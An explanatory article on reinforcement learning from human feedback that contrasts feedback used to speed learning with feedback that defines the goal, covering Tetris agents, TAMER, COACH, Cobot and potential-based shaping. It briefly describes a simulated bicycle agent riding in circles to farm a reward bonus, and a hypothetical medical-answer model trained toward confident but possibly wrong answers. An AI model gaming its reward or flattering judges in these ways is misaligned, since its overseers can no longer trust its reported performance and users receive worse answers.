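# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: sample efficiency versus preference alignment

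## Two uses of human feedback in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people watch what the agent does and judge it. Researchers have used those judgements both to help an agent learn a task in fewer trials and to tell it what it should be trying to do. The best-known example of the second use is training chatbots to give answers that people prefer. The two uses draw on similar techniques, and writers often discuss them under one name, but success means something different for each, so they need different tests of whether a method has failed.

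### A Tetris agent

The video game Tetris is a convenient example because researchers have trained agents on it since the 1990s. Pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time onto a grid, usually ten columns wide and twenty rows high. The player rotates each piece, slides it left or right and lets it land. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the next piece has no room. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) describes the usual research version, in which the state is the pattern of filled squares and the falling piece. An action is a final placement of that piece, and the median number of possible placements is 17. The environmental reward, the score that the task itself supplies, is one point per cleared row. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a placement in each state.

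What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ is the reward for the one after, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. One placement clears a row now and leads to no more cleared rows in the following two moves, so its return over three moves is 1. Another clears no rows now but leads to two being cleared on the third move, for a return of 2 × 0.81, or 1.62. The second placement is better, although its immediate reward is zero.

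The reward also defines the task. Some versions of Tetris give extra points for clearing four rows at once, and Algorta and Şimşek note that this makes a big difference to which policies score well, even though the board and pieces are the same. With the bonus, it can be worth leaving a deep gap at one side and waiting for the long piece, which would otherwise mostly add risk.

Learning this way is slow. A careless placement that buries an empty square may do no harm for dozens of moves and then help end the game, and the agent has only a row count to help it find the mistake. The pieces arrive at random, so even a good policy can have a bad game. The agent also can't try every state, because 200 squares, each full or empty, and seven possible falling pieces give about 10⁶¹ of them. *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists one well-known method that used 65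 million training samples to reach an average of 3,000 rows on a smaller ten-by-ten board. The paper's own method reached about 3,850 rows with 61,440 samples, and training takes three minutes in its fast simulator. A person placing a piece every two seconds would need about 34 hours to make 61,440 placements.

Slow learning therefore hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a great deal when each trial has real consequences. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave the example of a driving agent, which should not learn to drive by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians. They argued that people often know things about a task that could spare an agent many bad trials. Tetris supports their argument. Pierre Dellacherie, by his own account an average player, chose six features of the board, such as the number of buried holes, and tuned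 their weights by hand. Algorta and Şimşek report that his rule cleared 660,000 rows a game on average and that no learning program beat it until 2008. Many later agents learned with his features, so a good part of their skill came from his judgment about which features mattered.

### Helping with an objective and supplying one

People provide help like Dellacherie's features before learning starts. They can also help while the agent plays by giving evaluative feedback, a signal that recent behaviour was good or bad. The simplest way to use this feedback is to add it to the score. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write this as R′ = R + Rʰ, where R is the environmental reward, Rʰ the reward the person delivers, and R′ what the agent learns from. If a placement clears one row but buries a hole, and the trainer presses a button worth −1, the agent receives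 0 instead of 1. It gets the penalty at once instead of fifty moves later. Researchers call this shaping, the use of extra signals to speed up the learning of a task. In one variant that Najar and Chetouani describe, a model of the trainer's feedback replaces the trainer, and its weight shrinks over time. Once the weight is near zero, the agent is again maximising only cleared rows.

Other tasks have no ready-made score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a suitable reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. People can still recognise a clean table, so the designers ask for preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better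 of two pieces of behaviour, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The model's output then serves as the reward, so the person's judgements are the only thing that makes one policy better than another.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They cover only objectives that are "human defined", where human feedback is the only source of truth about the goal. They exclude shaping, feature engineering and other guidance that supplements an already fixed objective, where the outside information "does not define the task but only helps the agent in achieving it". The first use of feedback is therefore not RLHF by their definition, though others use the term more loosely.

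The two uses differ in the role the feedback plays, though the signals themselves may look identical, such as a button press. A rough test is whether the agent could still learn the task, given enough trials, if the person permanently stopped giving feedback. The person was helping the agent learn if it could, and was defining the task if nothing would remain to be learned.

Some work fits both categories. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), ignored the score, so the agent's objective came only from its trainer's signals. But the experimenters had fixed the objective beforehand, since they told the trainers what the score was, asked them to train for it, and graded the agents by it.

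### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Researchers in both lines of work call their methods sample-efficient, but they often mean different things. They may mean interaction efficiency, which is how few trials in its environment an agent needs to reach a given performance, or label efficiency, which is how few human judgements the method needs to get there. When Christiano and colleagues reported cutting "interaction complexity" by roughly three orders of magnitude, they meant interactions with people, who gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. A reader could easily mistake this for a thousandfold cut in the agents' own experience, but the agents still needed a great deal of practice. The researchers accepted this because simulated practice often costs far less than human time.

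A method can improve one kind of efficiency while worsening the other. The numbers below are invented. Three methods each train a Tetris agent until it clears 50 rows a game. Method A learns from the score alone. In method B, a trainer judges the agent's placements as it plays. Method C trains a reward model on occasional human comparisons and uses that model to train the agent. Each human judgement costs 5 cents. The last two columns give the total cost if a game costs 1 cent, as it might in a simulator, and if it costs $5, as it might on a machine that wears out and needs someone to reset it.

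| Method | Games | Human judgements | Cost at 1 cent a game | Cost at $5 a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: score only | 1,000 | 0 | $10.00 | $5,000 |
| B: trainer beside the agent | 10 | 1,000 | $50.10 | $100 |
| C: reward model from comparisons | 2,000 | 200 | $30.00 | $10,010 |

B needs a hundredth as many games as A, but it also needs a thousand human judgements, while A needs none. C needs a fifth as many judgements as B but 200 times as many games. Which method is most efficient therefore depends on the prices of games and judgements. In the simulator, A is cheapest, so human help isn't worth paying for. On the machine, B is cheapest by a wide margin. If the task has no score, A can't be used, and C becomes the best choice in the simulator.

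Recent work on robots and other agents with a person in the loop measures human effort separately from the agent's interaction with its environment. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a fixed limit on questions to a person and has the agent ask mainly when its learning has stalled. Counting questions is a crude measure of effort, because a thousand quick button presses may tire a trainer more or less than two hundred hard comparisons. According to *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with robots that work alongside people, researchers also measure the time each judgement takes and the mental load on the person giving it.

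*CueLearner* (2025) points out that an agent needs less human feedback when it can also see an environmental reward, because the reward provides part of the information. This is another reason not to compare label counts across the two uses. A shaping method that needs fifty judgements is not necessarily more sample-efficient than a preference method that needs five hundred, since the preference method has no environmental reward to learn from.

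### From human trainers to language models

The usual chronology runs from the first use to the second. In the 2000s, researchers had people train robots and software agents by reward: robotic dogs that learned tricks, an agent in a virtual kitchen that added its trainer's signals to the task's own reward, and, in 2009, TAMER. Two groups independently introduced learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended reward learning to larger neural networks and harder tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) dates the next period, when researchers applied the method to language models, from 2019 to 2022, and a third from 2023, after ChatGPT had made it famous. By then the aim was preference alignment, which means training a system to behave as people say they prefer.

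Early work on human feedback focused mostly on sample efficiency, but some of it also aimed to teach agents what people prefer. Knox and Stone opened their 2009 paper with the cost of trials, yet they expected three benefits besides lower sample complexity: agents could learn without a coded reward, lay users could teach "the policies which they prefer" and change their minds later, and agents might learn in more complex domains than they could manage alone. The first two are close to what developers of language models now want from human feedback, and Knox and Stone set out to test both. Cobot, a software agent from the early 2000s, operated in an online text world called LambdaMOO and adapted its behaviour to feedback from the people it met there. Its purpose was to please those users, not to improve a task score.

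The emphasis shifted, but both purposes were there throughout. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that was "economical with user feedback", and robotics researchers still use human feedback to shorten learning. Language-model training has meanwhile moved partly back towards scores. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a larger process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in areas such as mathematics and programming where a program can check the answer.

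### What each kind of experiment can measure

A Tetris trainer might wrongly believe that a tall stack on the left is good play. If she rewards it, the agent learns to build one. The stack soon reaches the top and the agent clears fewer rows, so anyone who checks the row count can see that the training went badly, even if the trainer is satisfied. Scores vary so much from game to game that researchers have to average over many games, but this noise is unrelated to the trainer's opinion, and averaging over more games reduces it.

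Suppose instead that the agent is a language model answering medical questions, and that the people judging it tend to prefer confident answers, right or wrong. Training makes the model more confident, and people asked to compare the two versions choose the new one. This comparison accurately measures what people prefer, but it is weak evidence that the answers improved, because the same bias affected both the training and the evaluation. New judges help somewhat because they will not share one trainer's quirks, but they may well share a mistake that most people make.

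The researchers who built these systems recognised the difference. Knox and Stone acknowledged that the real aim might be the trainer's subjective evaluation, but they graded their agents by the environmental reward, partly because measuring directly against the trainer's wishes was "impractical to impossible". Christiano and colleagues described two ways to evaluate an agent: researchers can hide a known reward function from the agent and use it to grade the result, or, if no reward function exists, ask a person whether the behaviour fits the goal. They added that the second situation is where their method would be useful in practice.

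The clearest measurements come from tasks that did not need human feedback to define them, and they carry over to other tasks only if people judge both kinds about equally well. That is plausible for a simulated robot doing a backflip, where a viewer can see the whole result, but much less plausible for a long answer on a subject the judge does not know. Any experiment in either line of research therefore needs evidence that the training worked, apart from the judgement that trained the agent. If the only such evidence is more human judgement, it matters whether that judgement could have caught the errors that the training introduced.

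## Experiments with people training agents on scored tasks

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an agent in the online text world LambdaMOO that learned only from its users' approval. Every few minutes, Cobot could act unprompted, choosing from nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic such as sports or politics, introduce two users to each other, remark on the mood of the room, or start a "roll call", a local word game in which people sign up to a shared sentiment. Users could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted gestures that users already made to one another, such as hugging and spanking, as weaker signals. Because tastes differed, it learned a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of those in the room.

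Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and users gave feedback on about one in twenty of them. Of the 254 people who took part, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. User M gave feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. This user strongly preferred roll calls, and Cobot's learned policy for M started one with probability 0.99. User S, who gave feedback only 69 times, preferred remarks about the room, and Cobot's policy for S made them 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice. The policies for most other users stayed close to random, probably because those users gave too little feedback or had no steady preference.

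The average reward fell over the five months, so by the usual measure the experiment failed. Isbell and colleagues argued that the fall did not mean users were growing less satisfied, because people who liked what Cobot was doing stopped bothering to reward it. Users M and S both gave less feedback even as Cobot came to match their tastes. But the researchers also thought that people in LambdaMOO prized novelty and tired of features they had once enjoyed, which would also lower rewards.

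Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, therefore checked whether the policy for each dedicated user matched the rewards that user had given. It did, almost perfectly for User M, and Cobot's behaviour shifted towards M's or S's favourites when either was in the room. This is good evidence that Cobot had learned from its feedback, but poor evidence that User M still enjoyed roll calls after months of them. Such doubts are much easier to settle when the task has its own score, as it did in most of the experiments below.

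### How people use a reward button

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) examined how people use rewards to train an agent. In the study, 18 people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could not give her instructions, only rewards between −1 and 1. The researchers paid them between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone afterwards. Sophie learned through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state and treats any reward as a result of what has just happened.

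All but one of the participants managed to teach the agent, Sophie, though they did not use the rewards as the algorithm assumed. The interface let people attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, which made no difference to Sophie's learning but helped show what they meant. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf was not progress on the task, so these rewards can only have meant "use this next". Participants had been told clearly that the rewards were feedback, but they also used them as guidance, which the algorithm credited to Sophie's last action. When the researchers later changed the agent to accept guidance as well as feedback, it learned better on several measures with a second group of users.

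On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was getting little right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to encourage the agent, or that they gave up on punishment because it did not visibly react. They had also expected feedback to decline, as it did with Cobot, but it rose through the first three quarters of the session. Participants said they eventually realized that their feedback was helping. The two findings need not conflict, because a paid session with a goal is a very different setting from five months in a chat room.

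Frequent positive feedback can mislead an agent that maximises return. Suppose a trainer wants an agent to put a cake in the oven and gives +1 for every step that looks reasonable. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that wanders around the kitchen forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. An agent that puts the cake in the oven straight away collects only 1, because the episode then ends, so wandering is the better policy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in earlier studies, agents that treated human feedback as ordinary reward often fell into such loops.

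### How TAMER learns

Knox and Stone's TAMER avoids the loop by not trying to maximize return. They assumed that a trainer who presses a button has already considered where an action will lead, so they treated the press as a judgment of the action itself. This makes the agent's problem much easier. It learns to predict the trainer's judgments from labelled examples, which is ordinary supervised learning, as in a spam filter, and chooses the action with the highest predicted rating.

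Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, describe each possible Tetris placement by how it would change 22 features of the board, such as the column heights and the number of buried holes. The agent's model gives each feature a weight, and its prediction is the weighted sum of the changes:

predicted feedback = w₁Δf₁ + w₂Δf₂ + …

Here Δf₁ is the change in the first feature and w₁ is its weight. The agent works this out for every legal placement and chooses the one with the highest prediction. When the trainer responds with a signal h, the agent corrects each weight:

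new wᵢ = wᵢ + α × (h − predicted feedback) × Δfᵢ

The step size α controls how much one signal from the trainer changes the model's weights. A simplified agent might have two features, the height of the tallest column and the number of holes. Both weights start at zero and α is 0.1. The agent places a piece that raises the tallest column by 1 and creates 2 holes, so the feature changes are (1, 2). It had predicted a signal of 0. The trainer presses the negative key once, so the signal h is −1 and the error is −1. The first weight becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1, and the second becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2.

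If the same placement comes up again, the agent now predicts (−0.1 × 1) + (−0.2 × 2) = −0.5. It predicts −0.1 for a placement that raises the column by 1 and buries nothing, so it ranks that placement higher. One key press has changed its prediction for every placement that buries squares, on any board. This is much of the reason a few minutes of pressing can be enough, but it also means that a careless press affects the agent's predictions just as widely.

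The agent makes no update when the trainer is silent, because she may have looked away or may be content. It also needs no random exploration. If it keeps doing something the trainer dislikes, her punishments lower the reward it predicts for that action until another action has a higher prediction, and the agent tries that one instead. This works only if the trainer knows what better play looks like. Knox and Stone published instructions for turning a standard reinforcement learning program into TAMER, mostly by removing or disabling parts of it. The programmer sets the discount factor to zero, turns off random exploration and replaces the environmental reward with the trainer's signal.

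An agent that ignores return learns quickly because its trainer does the hard part of foreseeing which placements will cause trouble later. But the agent then looks no further ahead than its trainer.

Tetris pieces fall slowly enough for a trainer to judge each placement, but in faster tasks a press arrives several actions late. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over the actions that might have prompted it. In one of their tasks the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that a press referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with all moments in that window equally likely. Counting back from a press in steps of 0.15 seconds, the most recent action gets no credit because it is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it. The one before it overlaps the window for 0.1 of its 0.4 seconds and gets a quarter of the credit. The two before that get three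 eighths each. The agent then applies the same correction as before, using the credit-weighted sum of the features.

### Sixty-six rows by the third game

Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris. Five had a background in AI, and four had none in computer science. They pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, and could press several times for emphasis. They were told nothing about the features or how the agent learned. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 rows on average. Knox and Stone compared this with other researchers' published results for programs that learned from the score alone.

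| Method | Rows at game 3 | Rows at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational learner (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last two programs eventually cleared thousands of times as many rows as TAMER, but they needed thousands of games to do so and were no better than chance after three games.

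The table's comparison is imperfect because Knox and Stone did not run these programs side by side with TAMER, and the rows come from different teams' experiments. The programs with the highest peaks also update their policies only after a batch of games, as many as 500 at a time, so they had not yet made any updates at game three. Their designers were working in simulators and had no reason to make them learn in fewer games.

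Knox and Stone's figures for policy iteration are hard to reconcile. They report that it began with hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 rows a game, which doesn't fit with "about 0" at game three. They also write that it reached several thousand rows after about 50 games, while their table shows no learning until game 100. The table also leaves out a program that learned faster than any other baseline. The team that built the relational learner had rejected a version that cleared about 42 rows by its third game, because it had begun to forget by the fifth and later played worse than at random. TAMER was clearly better than that program, but at game three it cleared about one and a half times as many rows, not ten times as many.

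The three games also leave out the trainers' own learning, since each trainer practised for two runs and the researchers reported only the third. Knox and Stone's published instructions allow about ten minutes for the first practice. The trainers then got advice on strategy, such as punishing anything connected with a bad habit and heavily rewarding a long-awaited move, and could practise with a fresh agent for as long as they liked. These practice games should all count for someone who will train only one agent, but they are negligible for someone who trains a new one every week.

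Nine trainers are also very few for a game as erratic as Tetris. Each contributed a single third game, so 65.89 is the average of nine games. One trainer's agent later cleared 809 rows in one game, which added about 90 rows to the group's average for that round. The gap between 66 rows and 5 is probably too wide to be due to luck. Luck is harder to rule out for the gap between trainers with and without a technical background, and Knox and Stone say they would need many more people to study it. They did show that people with no technical training could train an agent to play the game.

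### Mountain Car

The comparison was fairer in the second task, Mountain Car, in which a weak simulated car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to reach the top of a hill. The car loses one point for every time step, so a better score means a quicker climb. Knox and Stone had nineteen people train agents for three runs of up to twenty episodes, treated the first run as practice, and combined the other two.

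The researchers compared these agents with Sarsa, a method that learns from the environmental reward and was known to do well on this task. The Sarsa agents used the same features as TAMER to represent the car's position and speed. The researchers tuned one version for the best total score over the first 3 episodes and another for the best total over 20. Each version took fifty or more rounds of tuning, so the Sarsa agents benefited from a good deal of earlier practice that the episode counts don't include.

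On average, the human-trained TAMER agents did better throughout than the version tuned for 3 episodes. They beat the version tuned for 20 episodes for the first five episodes, then did about as well as it. Their total score over a whole run was higher than that of either version. This advantage is much smaller than the one in Tetris, and more believable. The four trainers with no computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better.

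The individual trainer mattered more than technical background. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa versions, and agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa version tuned for 20 episodes. Some of this spread must be luck, since the researchers picked the best and worst trainers using the same results they then plotted. Still, someone who uses the method will have one trainer, not the average of nineteen, and can't know in advance whether that trainer will be good or bad.

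Knox and Stone had the trainers with technical training drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. They also warned them that reaching the goal was not enough, because trainers who settled for "good enough" were one of the biggest dangers to the results. So the experiment tested whether people who knew what a high score required could teach it to the agent using two keys. That is useful to know, but it is a narrower question than whether people can teach an agent whatever they want.

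### Praise that depends on the learner

TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of each action is fixed or drifts slowly. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with treats towards one end and a mild electric shock towards the other. The ratings did not affect the dog, because the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance. In the third and last episode, it always avoided the green squares but took a detour.

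The participants differed only in what they had seen the dog do before. Some had watched it walk straight through the green squares for two episodes, some had watched it take the detour both times, and others had watched it take the shortest correct path. All of them then rated the first step of the same detour.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
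| Bad (walked through green) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (took the detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest path) | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. Their feedback depended on the agent's current policy as well as on the step, so they had no fixed opinion of the step for a program to store.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

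A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent has learned to take the best, V is about 3 and the middle action has an advantage of about −1. The best action's advantage is then about zero, because the agent already takes it. On this reading, we would expect Cobot's rewards to fall if its users were satisfied.

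The dog experiment is strong evidence that people's feedback on an action depends on what the dog did before, but weaker evidence that this feedback measures advantage. A dog that takes the detour every time is doing what it usually does, so its advantage should be about zero. People gave it an average of −18.3, the harshest of any group, although the difference from the third group was not statistically significant. They seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behavior and partly against the route they had asked for.

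Their algorithm, COACH, takes the idea literally. It has no model of the trainer and adjusts the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the feedback, π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, and θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy. The gradient ∇π(s, a) gives the direction to change those numbers to make the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes a recent action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback has no effect. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions being updated more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, this procedure converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

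The difference from TAMER appears when praise becomes weaker. Suppose a trainer has rewarded an action with a burst of presses, so that TAMER predicts a signal of 4 for it. Later she gives it a single press, meaning "yes, still right". The error is 1 − 4 = −3, so TAMER lowers its estimate of an action she has just praised. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many quick rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, it correctly stayed still, but it started driving after they rewarded it once for staying still.

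The researchers also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following the ball and going back and forth between the two objects, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three of the five and failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. There was no score, so success meant that the robot visibly did what its trainer had in mind, which is easy to check for a robot following a ball. The trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked and used techniques borrowed from animal training, so the test is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would manage in two minutes.

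### Bowling from raw pixels

In all these experiments somebody had already chosen useful features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) tried to do without them. They replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, and their agent played the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. Such a network has far too many parameters to learn from a few hundred key presses, so they used two shortcuts. Before any human was involved, they trained part of the network on images from random play to compress the screen from 51,200 numbers to 100. During training, they stored every piece of feedback and reused it, so the network kept learning between presses.

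Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen minutes. A session produced around a thousand pieces of feedback. After seven minutes of training, the average agent scored higher than the average trainer had. After fifteen, it had passed a professional game tester's score from an earlier study, and six of the nine agents beat the person who had trained them. Five more people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screen images, and those agents learned nothing useful.

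Warnell and colleagues also ran two leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time, Double DQN and A3C, which learned from the game's score. Neither made meaningful progress in fifteen minutes. Such methods normally need tens of millions of frames, and fifteen minutes of this game is only about 18,000. Published agents trained with these methods for 50 to 100 million steps are a better comparison, but they still scored only between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270. So on this game the human-trained agents learned faster and reached higher scores.

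The Bowling result is limited evidence that the trade-off between early speed and final performance had disappeared, because the game favoured human feedback. The player makes a few decisions per ball, and the score does not change until the pins fall. This delay makes it hard for a program to learn from points, but a person can see earlier that the ball is heading for the gutter. Warnell and colleagues chose Bowling because existing methods did badly on it, and they tested no other game. Their human standard was also modest, as most people are not very good at a video game after two attempts. The fifteen minutes do not include the trainers' practice or the images used to teach the network to compress the screen.

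The experiment does show that a person watching an agent can train it with little interaction between the agent and its environment. By contrast, in Christiano and colleagues' method, which uses comparisons instead of ratings, the agent took on the order of 10 million simulated steps while people gave feedback. That is impossible for an agent without a simulator.

### Early speed and final performance

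In all three games, people trained agents to a decent standard within minutes, and some of the trainers in Tetris and Mountain Car could not program. The groups were small and the comparisons were flawed, but the result recurred even though the flaws differed. It should hold for any task where a person can recognise a good move within a few seconds of seeing it.

TAMER's final performance in Tetris stayed at 66 rows. Other researchers had cleared hundreds of thousands with much the same features, so the features were not the cause. Knox and Stone suspected the way TAMER updates its weights one signal at a time, or that a weighted sum is good enough to choose placements but too crude to predict a person's approval. Most trainers had also stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could make the agent play any better. Knox and Stone suggested relying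 on the trainer early on and on the environmental reward later, which requires a way to combine the two.

The agent's row count was thousands of times lower than that of the best programs. Without this measure, the agent would have looked finished, because its trainers were satisfied, or at least out of ideas.

A score is less useful for finding out whether an agent learned what its trainer personally wanted. Knox and Stone hoped that lay users could teach the policies they prefer. To test this, researchers would need trainers who want different things from the same game, and a way to check that each trainer's agent plays as she wanted. In Tetris, for example, one trainer might want to keep the stack low and tidy, while another might want to take risks to clear four rows at once. In the Tetris study, everyone had the same target. Knox and Stone's email to the AI students asked them to train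 an agent "to your preference", but it also offered a choice of Russian vodka or a good dinner to whoever's agent scored the most.

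## Theory and simulation of feedback added to a task's own reward

An agent that learned from both its trainer's feedback and the score might improve as quickly as TAMER at first and still play well in the end. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two as complementary. Human feedback carries a lot of information but contains mistakes, while the environmental reward carries little information but is correct by definition because it defines the task. The difficulty is combining them without letting the trainer's mistakes change the task.

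### Where feedback can enter

A typical agent receives a reward, uses it to update its estimates Q(s, a) of the return from each action, derives a policy from them, and picks an action. Najar and Chetouani sort methods by which of these steps the trainer's advice affects. In the table, Ĥ(s, a) is a model's prediction of how the trainer would rate the action, as in TAMER, and β is the weight the agent gives that prediction.

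| Where feedback enters | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reward | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Value estimate | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Policy | π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a) |
| Choice of action | a = k × (agent's action) + (1 − k) × (trainer's action) |

In the policy formula, π_R is the probability that the agent would choose the action based on the environmental reward, and π_F is the probability based on the feedback alone. The last formula suits numerical actions, such as steering angles. If the agent would turn the wheel 10 degrees, the trainer suggests 30, and k is 0.5, the agent turns it 20. The agent stores nothing about the advice and learns only from what happens next.

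Action biasing uses the formula for value estimates, but only when the agent chooses an action. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), without changing Q. Suppose a Tetris agent has correctly learned that one placement is worth 5 rows and another 4, but its trainer prefers the worse one, so Ĥ is −1 for the better placement and +1 for the worse. With β at 2, the totals are 3 and 6, and the agent makes the worse placement. If β shrinks by 2% after every game, the agent switches to the better placement after 69 games. It has cleared fewer rows by following the trainer's preference, but its estimates of 5 and 4 have not changed. If the same ratings had been permanently added to the reward, the agent would have been maximising a different sum, and more practice would not have corrected it.

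### Potential-based shaping

Adding to the reward can go wrong even when no human trainer is involved. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a bonus for riding towards it. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. As Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Randløv and Alstrøm had not punished the agent for riding away from the goal, so it could earn the bonus again on every lap.

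Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough rating of how good it is to be there. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ must then be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that an agent learning from R + F has exactly the same optimal policies as one learning from R alone. This is because the discounted bonuses along any path mostly cancel when added together. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the next contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and later potentials cancel in the same way. The sum is −Φ(s₀) plus a final term that shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. The agent's choices can't affect where it started, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy from that state by the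 same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the final term doesn't shrink, so the theorem also requires that the task always ends and that the end state has a potential of zero. In one example, a task has two states, Far and Near, and a goal that can be reached only from Near. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.25. The potentials are −2 for Far, −1 for Near and 0 for the goal. The alternative is a naive bonus of +1 for every move toward the goal.

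| Move | Potential-based bonus | Naive bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Far to Near | +1 | +1 |
| Near to goal | +1 | +1 |
| Near back to Far | −1 | 0 |
| One lap (Far to Near to Far), less 0.5 for the moves | −0.5 | +0.5 |

An agent that goes straight from Far to the goal collects 11.5 under either scheme. If it does 100 laps first, it ends with 61.5 under the naive bonus, and more laps would raise that total. Under the potential-based bonus, the same laps reduce its total by 50 points, as they would with no bonus.

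Ng and his co-authors also proved that only bonuses of this form are safe whatever the task's rewards and dynamics. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

The theorem doesn't specify which potential to use. The ideal is the state's true value under the best policy, because the shaped reward then immediately shows how much worse an action is than the best one, and the agent doesn't need to look ahead. Designers don't know that value, but they can estimate it. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues had an agent cross a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and moves went the intended way about 80% of the time. They estimated a square's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so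 a square 16 moves away had a potential of −20.

Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. A bad potential therefore does limited damage, because it acts as a bad starting estimate that experience will correct, though possibly slowly.

Human feedback rarely has the required form. For example, if a trainer presses a button for "good" whenever the agent approaches the goal but does nothing when it turns back, the trainer is giving the agent the naive bonus.

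### Combining a trainer's model with the score

Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining a finished TAMER model with environmental reward on Mountain Car. They used the models from two of their nineteen earlier trainers, one whose performance was about average and the one who performed best. In each run, a Sarsa agent learned from environmental reward with the model's help for 500 episodes. They ran each combination at least 30 times.

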